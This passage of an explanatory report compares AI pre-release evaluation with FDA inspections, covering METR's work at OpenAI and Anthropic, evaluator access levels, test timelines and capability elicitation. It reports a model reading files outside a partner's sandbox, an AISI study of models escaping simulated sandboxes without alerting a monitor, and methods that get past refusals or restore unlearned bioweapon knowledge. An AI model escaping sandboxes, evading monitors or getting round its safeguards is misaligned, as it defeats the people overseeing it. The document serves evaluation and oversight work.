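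OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also revised the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on the text. METR admitted considering whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but stood by its substantive claims.

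### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

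METR was already working on a much deeper study of whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the evidence it received. Anthropic shared internal measurements from training, figures for the computing power used in each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

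Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

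The newer internal models made a lasting change in Anthropic's pace look more likely. With only the public models, someone could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace. METR also learned when a model had become available to most employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

Internal evidence can also mislead. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is right, research may not speed up by the same amount, because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for the same training run.

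METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private version of the report gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2, described as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

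Readers could check very little of this. The opening of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was an improvement on its 2025 review, in which it could not reveal which of its assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

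Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This is plausible, since evidence about what speeds up research also shows competitors how to speed up theirs. But AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a simpler and stronger claim than METR's estimate for well-specified tasks. Skeptics of AI hype can reasonably complain that much of the evidence that would help readers judge either claim is secret.

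### What METR wants developers to disclose

METR has also proposed a way for developers to give the public regular evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. It covers three subjects:

- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models' tendencies, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse ones.
- **Control:** whether the agents working inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
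- **Acceleration:** how much AI is speeding up the growth of the company's own AI capabilities.

Developers would work with METR to produce and share this evidence. METR is recommending a role for itself, though an unpaid one.

In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims. The claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, in Cotra's view, and the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore argues that evaluators should investigate the important questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means and tell a competent evaluator from one that a company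 had chosen for being friendly.

Cotra's objection is strong against a claim like "the risk is very low" but weaker against a narrower factual claim like "we released the model we tested". An evaluator can check the narrower kind without a theory of AI risk, just as an FDA inspector can recognise a forged consent form without having an opinion about the drug.

The proposal depends on companies being willing to publish. Anthropic wanted to keep secret most of the evidence on acceleration that METR was keenest to share.

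### Compared with an FDA inspection

| | FDA inspection of a clinic | METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to examine | The FDA | METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions; OpenAI set the dates | METR chose its methods; Anthropic could refuse requests |
| Notice | Usually up to five days; generally none after a complaint | Visits by agreement | Access by agreement |
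| Originals or answers | Original records and the systems that hold them | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI extracted, plus interviews | Internal data that Anthropic supplied, plus interviews |
| After a bad finding | The FDA can discard the data, send a warning letter or move to disqualify the investigator | METR can publish, subject to redaction | METR can publish, subject to redaction |

An AI developer faces much milder consequences than a clinic would for refusing access to its records. The law requires a clinic to open its records to the FDA, while METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset. OpenAI granted several requests, which improved the investigation, but a less willing company could have stopped cooperating after the first two days.

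Advance notice also creates a risk that the company will delete transcripts, which takes seconds, whereas inventing a long transcript that matches thousands of messages from other agents would be difficult. OpenAI told METR that it had copied the message board's data on 20 July, nine days before the two sides agreed on the investigation. If an outside body had held that copy, METR could have confirmed that nobody changed it afterwards. Notice would matter less for evaluators already inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November.

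The OpenAI investigation came closest to an FDA inspection in the records it used. The transcripts were source records, even though OpenAI selected them. The Mythos 5.1 assessment relied mostly on scores and answers from the company, and METR could not trace a score back to the individual attempts without their transcripts.

METR can respond to a bad finding only through publication and persuasion. When it found in the spring that Anthropic's report did not support its own conclusion, METR reviewed the company's planned changes and promised to conduct a further review if the final version affected its opinion. It could not require the changes or restrict the model in the meantime.

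METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in quickly, on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. The FDA was slower in the Ketek case, sending the drug's maker a warning letter five years after inspecting the Alabama clinic.

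## Deciding how much model access to give, and for how long

METR's visits to OpenAI and its study at Anthropic were unusual. In most pre-release tests, the evaluator works from outside the company, gets some version of the model and must report by a fixed date. The developer decides which version to provide, what else to tell the evaluator about the model and how long the work can take. Charnock and colleagues treat model access, model information and time as three separate choices.

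A developer can give evaluators different amounts of model access, documentation and time, but more of one seldom makes up for a lack of another. An evaluator who has read every document about a model may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, if they don't examine the model's internals. Extensive documentation is also of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read it.

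### From no access to full access

An evaluator with no access before release can only test the product afterward, as a customer would. Filters may block the most important questions, and request limits may keep the sample too small to support a conclusion. The developer avoids any leak through evaluators, but customers will already have access to any dangerous ability an outsider finds.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected US organisations. Anthropic had recently paused some outside cyber tests after an incident that it blamed partly on its security controls, but eWeek left the reason for the change open.

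Black-box access before release lets an evaluator send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The developer can make this much more useful than a customer's access by switching off the filters, showing the raw chain of thought, or providing checkpoints from several stages of training. It can also provide a version without trained refusals, so that the evaluator can measure abilities that refusals would hide.

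For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK institute AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards off. Both solved the test, a practice corporate network whose designers had planted no way in. AISI warned that the results do not describe the models with their safeguards on. Readers who suspect hype need that warning because a headline about the break-in could easily leave it out.

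Even black-box access has risks for the developer. A dishonest evaluator could use the version without refusals to plan a real cyberattack, and anyone who can send enough questions can use the answers to train an imitation of the model.

The main weakness for the evaluator is that rare behaviour may never show up. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who asks it 50 times has only a 5% chance of seeing that answer, and would need to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance.

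Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, which can remove much of this guesswork. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, each given the tokens before it, the chance of the whole answer is

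0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. Developers usually supply the logarithms of these numbers, called log-probabilities, which the evaluator adds up instead of multiplying. The method is less useful when a model could phrase the same dangerous advice in thousands of ways, or when it has to use tools and react to the results, as in the practice break-in.

Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or further training of the model on the evaluator's own examples. This can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed. The developer may also let the evaluator see how its safety filters score each request. The risks increase with the level of access. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its structure, and a leaked list of ways past the filters would help attackers.

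White-box access lets an evaluator see all of the model's internal states, including its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and its gradients (which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output). The evaluator can use gradients to search systematically for an input that gets past the model's refusals, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. The evaluator can also check activations for signs of lying when an answer looks innocent, and can choose the examples used in further training and what that training rewards and penalises.

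This much internal detail poses a risk to the developer because it may allow someone to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including its weights. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, meaning one with private weights. The evidence for the benefits of white-box access comes from models with public weights.

### What the evaluator learns about the model

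Model information covers the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, and the developer's own tests and safety measures. For example, a list of the topics removed from the training data helps an evaluator predict what the model never learned. The system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model, can show whether the model failed to answer because it was told not to.

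A developer can share anything from a yes-or-no statement about its own test results to the full transcripts. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

The taxonomy combines all three choices into three access levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including checkpoints, chain of thought and a version without refusals | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds all activations and gradients, custom training objectives and full access to the filters |
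| The developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Meant for | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk | A significant jump in ability | A step change in ability when the release depends on the tests, or a case where technical tools can protect the model's secrets |

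Charnock and colleagues think level 2 is clearly within developers' reach today, and they describe level 3 as experimental. They based all three levels on public information, so private arrangements may go further. They also contradict themselves about time at level 1, calling it "minimal" in one passage but asking for at least 20 business days in the specification.

The levels are hard to apply because the right one depends on how dangerous the model is, which is what the tests are supposed to find out. A developer that believes its new model is a minor update will offer level 1, and if that belief is wrong, the evaluator may lack the access needed to discover it. Starting at level 1 and increasing access after a worrying result would help only if level 1 tests can reveal the danger.

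Full transcripts appear only at level 3, although the FDA receives the equivalent records for an ordinary new drug. Developers have no technical reason to withhold transcripts until an evaluator has white-box access, because transcripts contain no weights. Charnock and colleagues say that developers can mix levels, so a developer could share the transcripts of its own tests while giving only black-box access to the model.

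### How long evaluators have had

Developers often report that outsiders tested a model without saying how long the test lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the test lengths that system cards and evaluators' reports do state. The blogger used an AI model for the research and spot-checked its work. The table's rows up to GPT-5.5 come from that post, and newer models have since replaced all the models in them.

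| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented window | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | History |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | History |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | History |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | History |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | Access seven days before launch | History |
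| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | History |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | History |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | History |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Length not stated; no formal assessment | History |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | History |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Autumn 2026 |
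| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK institute | No access before release | Autumn 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 15 business days, with updated versions for the last week | Autumn 2026 |

The table omits Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 because their access windows are unconfirmed, though someone may have tested them. The models with published windows may also be unrepresentative, since developers have more reason to publish a long window than a short one.

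None of the documented working periods clearly reached 20 business days, the length described as appropriate in most cases in the EU's code of practice, so most of these evaluations fell short of even level 1 on time alone. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest. METR received a first checkpoint four weeks before the release, worked for three weeks and delivered preliminary results six days before the release.

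Google has published less about its outside testers. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports a complaint that the company's first account of Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations". Google also refused at first to confirm whether the UK institute had taken part, but later said the institute had. For Gemini 3, Google did not name the testers, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found hard to understand. A named tester could at least confirm that it had found nothing alarming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names the UK institute and Apollo Research and gives each its own section.

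In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment but gave it only a C+. OpenAI ranked first partly because it works with a variety of outside testers.

### What fits into three days

An evaluator with only a few days can run tests that already exist. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on Monday 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings that Friday, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It had a set of biology tests ready, with scores from human experts and earlier models for comparison. On one set of difficult virology questions, the model scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for the experts.

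The most useful discovery of the first week came from a SecureBio test that asks a model to help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. With OpenAI's filters, called classifiers, switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models tested in the same way had refused them all. Anyone who got past the classifiers could therefore have got the model to answer almost all of these requests.

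On 6 November OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so an evaluator with only the customer's version would have seen nothing wrong. SecureBio found the problem quickly because it had a version with the classifiers off, a finished test, and past results that made the change obvious.

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments. That decision was more informative to readers than a reassuring report based on the wrong tests would have been.

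The practice break-in shows what evaluators would use extra days for. Suppose the evaluator gets the model on Monday morning and runs fifty attempts overnight. On Tuesday the staff read the transcripts, discover that a broken tool ended twenty of the attempts, repair it and run them again. On Wednesday they have to write the report. If the second batch suggests that the model recognised the network as a test, they have no time to build a more realistic network.

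With a month, the same team could spend the second week building a new network and the third training the model on examples of hacking, to see whether it had been performing below its ability. In the fourth week, the team could repeat the important tests on the version the developer plans to release. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new methods or rerun failed tests. SecureBio's result shows that short access limits some evaluations much more than others.

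### What the FDA's deadlines can teach

For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA first takes 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It then aims to decide whether to approve the drug within ten months, or within six for a priority review, which is mainly for drugs that could greatly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The whole process should therefore take about a year, or about eight months with priority review, and the agency tries to meet these goals for 90% of applications.

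In June 2025 the FDA announced a much faster route, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, for products that serve what it considers national priorities. The FDA aims to decide on these applications in one to two months. The company has to send the manufacturing section and the draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, so some of the work begins before the official review period starts.

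Ten months is about 210 working days, 70 times as many as the UK institute had with Claude Opus 4.6. Even a one-month voucher review would be longer than any working period in the table. But the ratio is misleading because FDA reviewers mostly study finished trials of a drug they have often known for years, whereas AI evaluators have to run the experiments as well as interpret them.

A drug also stays the same during the review, while developers often change a model until shortly before release. An evaluator who starts early may therefore test a version that customers never use, but waiting for the final version may leave only days for testing. The FDA faces a similar problem when a company submits a major addition to its application during the review, and it can then extend its deadline by three months. When OpenAI sent SecureBio updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio had a week until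 its final report, and OpenAI released the model four days after the report.

Delay is harmful in both fields. Patients may suffer or die while they wait for a good drug. An AI model that spent ten months in review could be out of date by the time it is released, and its developer would have lost most of the income from it. A long wait may also delay safety improvements.

These costs are a good argument against ten months, but they do not justify only three days. Developers can let evaluators start on early versions while training continues. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in 2024, giving outside testers snapshots starting in early March, before a mid-May launch. Evaluators still need time to repeat their main tests on the final version, since a safeguard can change between versions, as one did in GPT-6.2 Astra.

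### What developers fear, and how strong the reasons are

The most serious objection to deeper access is that someone might steal the weights. A rival or a criminal with a copy could immediately run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer could not get the copy back. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026).

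That leak is a strong argument against sending evaluators a copy of the model, but a much weaker one against giving them access through an interface, because the researchers had the files themselves. Among the security incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe, it is the only one in which a model leaked through outsiders the developer had approved. In another, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets. A third involved suspected copying through OpenAI's public interface.

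Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights because people can carry them in their heads. An evaluator who works with several developers might accidentally pass a technique from one to another. Developers already take a similar risk with employees, who know far more than evaluators and can leave for a competitor. Each additional person still adds some risk, so it makes sense to give each evaluator only the information their test requires. Details of how a company prepares its training data, for example, are valuable to a competitor and unnecessary for many tests.

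Transcripts can also contain hazardous knowledge. The record of a successful biology test may include instructions that the developer wants to keep from the public. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive passages that are not essential to the result and giving the most dangerous reports only to evaluators with strong security. The hazard is mostly a reason to restrict publication. SecureBio, for example, published the model's score for evading DNA screening without explaining how to evade it, while its staff virologists could examine the dangerous answers.

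The last objection is that setting up secure access takes engineers' time, and they are likely to be busiest just before a release. A standard contract and a single contact person would reduce the work, but giving several evaluators white-box access would still be a considerable burden. Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits might outweigh this burden, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. But companies choose the assessments they find worthwhile, so their volunteering is weak evidence about the deeper ones they have declined.

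### The Royal United Services Institute's matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to sort these risks by type of access. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, and consulted 39 experts, some from AI companies. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of security failure. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly.

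The table gives the ratings for five kinds of access. A dash means that the matrix lists no such risk.

| What the evaluator can use | Theft of the model | Learning enough to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Getting past its safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, read-only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
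| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| The developer's test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The full matrix also covers stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends, which can make any kind of access more dangerous, even black-box access. Overall, Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. They consider access to prompts, outputs, and the developer's test data and results the least risky.

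The low overall rating for test data and results weakens the case for keeping transcripts from evaluators. The main danger in sharing transcripts is an accidental leak, which careful storage can make less likely. Training data would help a competitor much more, and an evaluator can often do without it.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative. The ratings are informed opinions about what could go wrong, not counts of past leaks by evaluators, and many of the dangers are still hypothetical. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in making access look risky, although Hurel and colleagues argue for secure access and against blanket restrictions. The ratings are also not tied to any particular safeguards, so a "high" for reading a model's internals would mean something different if the evaluator could see them only through a locked-down interface.

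### Letting evaluators in without letting the weights out

A developer can invite evaluators to a room on its premises, where they read documents or work on company computers and take nothing away. Other industries already rely on such rooms, with staff screening and escorts. This arrangement works well for reading a file of transcripts but less well for a month of experiments, because evaluators have to travel and may not be able to bring their own software. The company can also see what they look at, which could make a surprise test difficult.

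Evaluators can do some white-box work remotely through an interface. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends commands such as "train the model on these examples" or "return the activations for this prompt". The developer can log every command, restrict the interface to the agreed test and make the account expire on a set date. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls like these, along with a security check that evaluators must pass before they get access.

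Interfaces reduce the risk of theft but do not remove it, because someone who collects enough internal data may be able to reconstruct part of the model. They also protect the evaluator less than the developer, because the evaluator sees only what the server returns and cannot easily tell whether the server is running the model the developer plans to release.

Secure enclaves could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's secret test questions. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer chip that runs an agreed program and hides the data inside, even from the people who operate the machine. The developer could load the model and the evaluator could load the questions, and each would get the agreed results without seeing the other's input. The chip can also certify which program it ran. A related tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove mathematically that a certain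 model produced a certain result without revealing the model.

Neither tool is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate. Current enclaves, for instance, require all parties to be online at the same time. Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than investigations, in which the evaluator uses each result to decide what to do next.

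An evaluator also has to contain the model, which may get out of the test environment. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in an outside partner's sandbox, a closed-off test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Even a completely honest evaluator therefore needs good security of its own if it tests hacking skills on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

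### How the FDA keeps companies' secrets

Drug companies cannot use secrecy as a reason to withhold information, such as formulas and manufacturing methods, from FDA reviewers. Federal law forbids FDA employees to reveal trade secrets, and those who do can lose their jobs and go to prison. Ethics rules also bar most FDA employees from owning shares in drug companies. The agency normally does not acknowledge that an unapproved application exists unless the company has made it public. After approval, it publishes its reviewers' reports with trade secrets blacked out.

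The law cannot prevent every leak. In December 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and took documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, some of which later appeared online. Drug companies can tolerate this risk more easily than AI developers, because patents still protect a drug after its formula becomes known. A patent would do little to stop a foreign government or a criminal group from using a stolen copy of a model.

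The risk of stolen weights is therefore a better reason for special precautions than trade secrets in general. The FDA gives its reviewers full information and controls what they may pass on. An AI developer could share its test records with evaluators on the same terms, since the records contain no weights, and let them use the model only through an interface.

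## Making sure a model shows what it can do

An evaluator with the right version of a model, enough time and a sound test can still record a zero for something the model can do. The results also depend on elicitation, which includes everything from the wording of the task to any further training. The nearest equivalent in drug research is the dose, since a trial that gives patients too little of a drug will miss its side effects.

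### One break-in, four results

In the practice break-in, the model has to fetch a hidden file from a closed network. Suppose the evaluator begins with only a one-sentence prompt asking for the file. The model cannot run commands, so it describes how a break-in usually goes and fails all 50 attempts.

The evaluator then adds tools, including a command line and software that shows the model the result of each command. The model now gets the file in 1 of 50 attempts (2%).

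A criminal can keep trying, so the evaluator also works out the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This figure is higher because it covers repeated attempts, not because the model is more skilled.

Finally, the evaluator trains the model on worked examples of other break-ins. The model then succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried five times would have a 67% chance of getting the file.

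All of these invented results are correct, but which one is useful depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. The bare prompt is closest to how a casual user would use a chatbot. A criminal gang would build tools and try repeatedly. Anyone who steals the weights could train the model further, and so could ordinary customers if the developer sells fine-tuning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* to measure abilities "at a level relevant to the evaluation objective", which isn't always the model's maximum. A hospital that wants to know how a model will perform on an ordinary day needs a typical result, whereas a test for dangerous abilities should be at least as thorough as an attacker would be.

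### What 50 failures can prove

Zero successes do not prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A model that fails all 50 attempts could plausibly still have a success rate as high as 5.8%. If it fails all 300 of 300 attempts, that upper limit drops to 1.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same limits.

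Even a 1.0% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Only runs in which the model could properly attempt the task count toward the bound. If a broken tool ended 20 of the 50 runs, only 30 count as failures, and the bound rises to 9.5%. A reader who sees only "0 out of 50" cannot make this correction.

Both bounds hold only for the elicitation used. The evaluator could run the bare prompt 10,000 times without a success and put the rate below 0.03%, yet the same model would still succeed 2% of the time with tools and 20% after training. More attempts make the estimate for one setup more precise, but they don't show how the model would do with a better setup or on a different network.

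### Settings that can hide an ability

When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer controls much of the process of drawing out what the model can do. A test can miss a capability even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because a setting that makes sense for customers may be wrong for a test.

| Setting | How it can hide an ability | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
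| Refusals | The model declines the task and the grader records a failure | Transcripts, or a version that does not refuse |
| Filters | A separate program blocks the question or the answer | The filter's log, or a run with the filters off |
| Reasoning effort | The model stops working on a problem before it reaches a solution | A rerun at a higher setting |
| Rate limits | The evaluator completes too few attempts, or a long task stops halfway | A count of completed attempts |
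| Tools | A missing or faulty tool makes one step impossible | Transcripts, or a person trying the task with the same tools |
| Serving setup | The evaluator gets a compressed copy, or one that can take in less text | Comparison with scores from another source |

Refusals can change a test result a great deal. For *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK institute AISI tested whether models could get out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results for a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, the model got out without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made. But that figure leaves out runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of its runs in the study. If the refusal rate was the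 same in that sandbox, counting refusals as failures would cut the result to about 16%. The higher figure is more useful for judging what the model could do if someone removed its refusals, while the lower one is closer to how this version behaved. Readers need both, and can't calculate one from the other without the number of refusals.

Faulty tools are harder to separate from a lack of skill. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to the products and tools around the model, not necessarily to the model's ability. Nobody can tell from the scores how well the teams would have done with working tools.

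The International Network advises evaluators to check that a model is being served properly by comparing a few early results with the developer's scores or other published evaluations and looking into any large difference. This should reveal an accidental fault that makes the model worse at everything. It would not reveal a version that was weaker in only one subject, such as virology, unless the comparison included questions on that subject.

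### When the tester makes a model look too dangerous

Testers can also overestimate a model by giving it hints or an unrealistically easy target. The model may find the answer online or in a file left in the test environment. Cheating made METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol hard to interpret.

A subtler mistake is adjusting the prompt on the same tasks that produce the final score. As with the 20 versions of the practice break-in, a tester who tries enough wordings will probably find one that scores well by luck, and that wording would lose its advantage on new tasks.

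The International Network recommends splitting the tasks to avoid this. Evaluators look closely at two to five of them, use 70–80% of the tasks to improve the setup, and keep the remaining 20–30% for a single final test. The network calls failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The split is harder to apply to small tests, since an evaluator with 20 tasks would have only four to six left for the final score.

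Participants' opinions about how much a model helped can also exaggerate the danger. In the exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. They were guessing, and a comparison group working without the model would be better evidence. The exercise may have understated the model's ability because of the tools and overstated its usefulness because of the guesses.

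### Does changing the model reveal more than prompting it?

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared outside prompting with deeper access. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are kinds of training meant to remove a particular subject from a model, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved versions at several stages of training and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models.

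They then tried to recover the lost knowledge with five methods that change only the prompt and six that change the model's internal activations or weights. They measured success with multiple-choice biology questions, on which guessing would score about 25%. The table shows results for the original model and four of the unlearning methods.

| Model | Score before the attempts | After the best prompting method | After the best change to the model |
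|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only write prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the dangerous knowledge, but brief further training brought most of it back. Tamper attack resistance held up best, but models trained this way often produced text that wasn't fluent, so few people would want to use them.

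The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompting method on 64 of the 65 models. Because the prompting methods the researchers had chosen might have been too weak, AISI also supplied one of its own, which most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat AISI's method on 60 of the 65 models.

Deeper access did not help with the original model, where prompting raised the score by five points and changing the model by only one. This also suggests that the further training mostly uncovered knowledge rather than teaching new biology, although a model that already knew the subject had less left to learn. The benefit of fine-tuning in this experiment came from undoing suppression, so the results give little reason to expect a similar gain from a model that nobody has tried to suppress.

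Che and colleagues also found that changing a model helps a little in predicting how it will respond to prompts nobody has tried yet. When they predicted each model's worst result from four test methods, the correlation with the actual result was 0.77 using prompting alone and 0.83 using a mixture of methods.

For a model whose weights stay private, a fine-tuned result can overstate what customers could do today. With representation rerouting, a customer who had only these five prompting methods would get 28%, not the 66% reached by fine-tuning. The higher figure indicates what could happen if the weights leaked or someone found a better prompt. The size of the effect may also be different for today's leading models, which are much larger than Llama-3-8B, and for tasks very unlike answering multiple-choice questions, such as breaking into a network.

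*TamperBench* (2026) continues this work with a common set of tests for modified models. It measures general ability as well as harmful answers. Both matter because a modification that removes a model's refusals may also damage its skills.

### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

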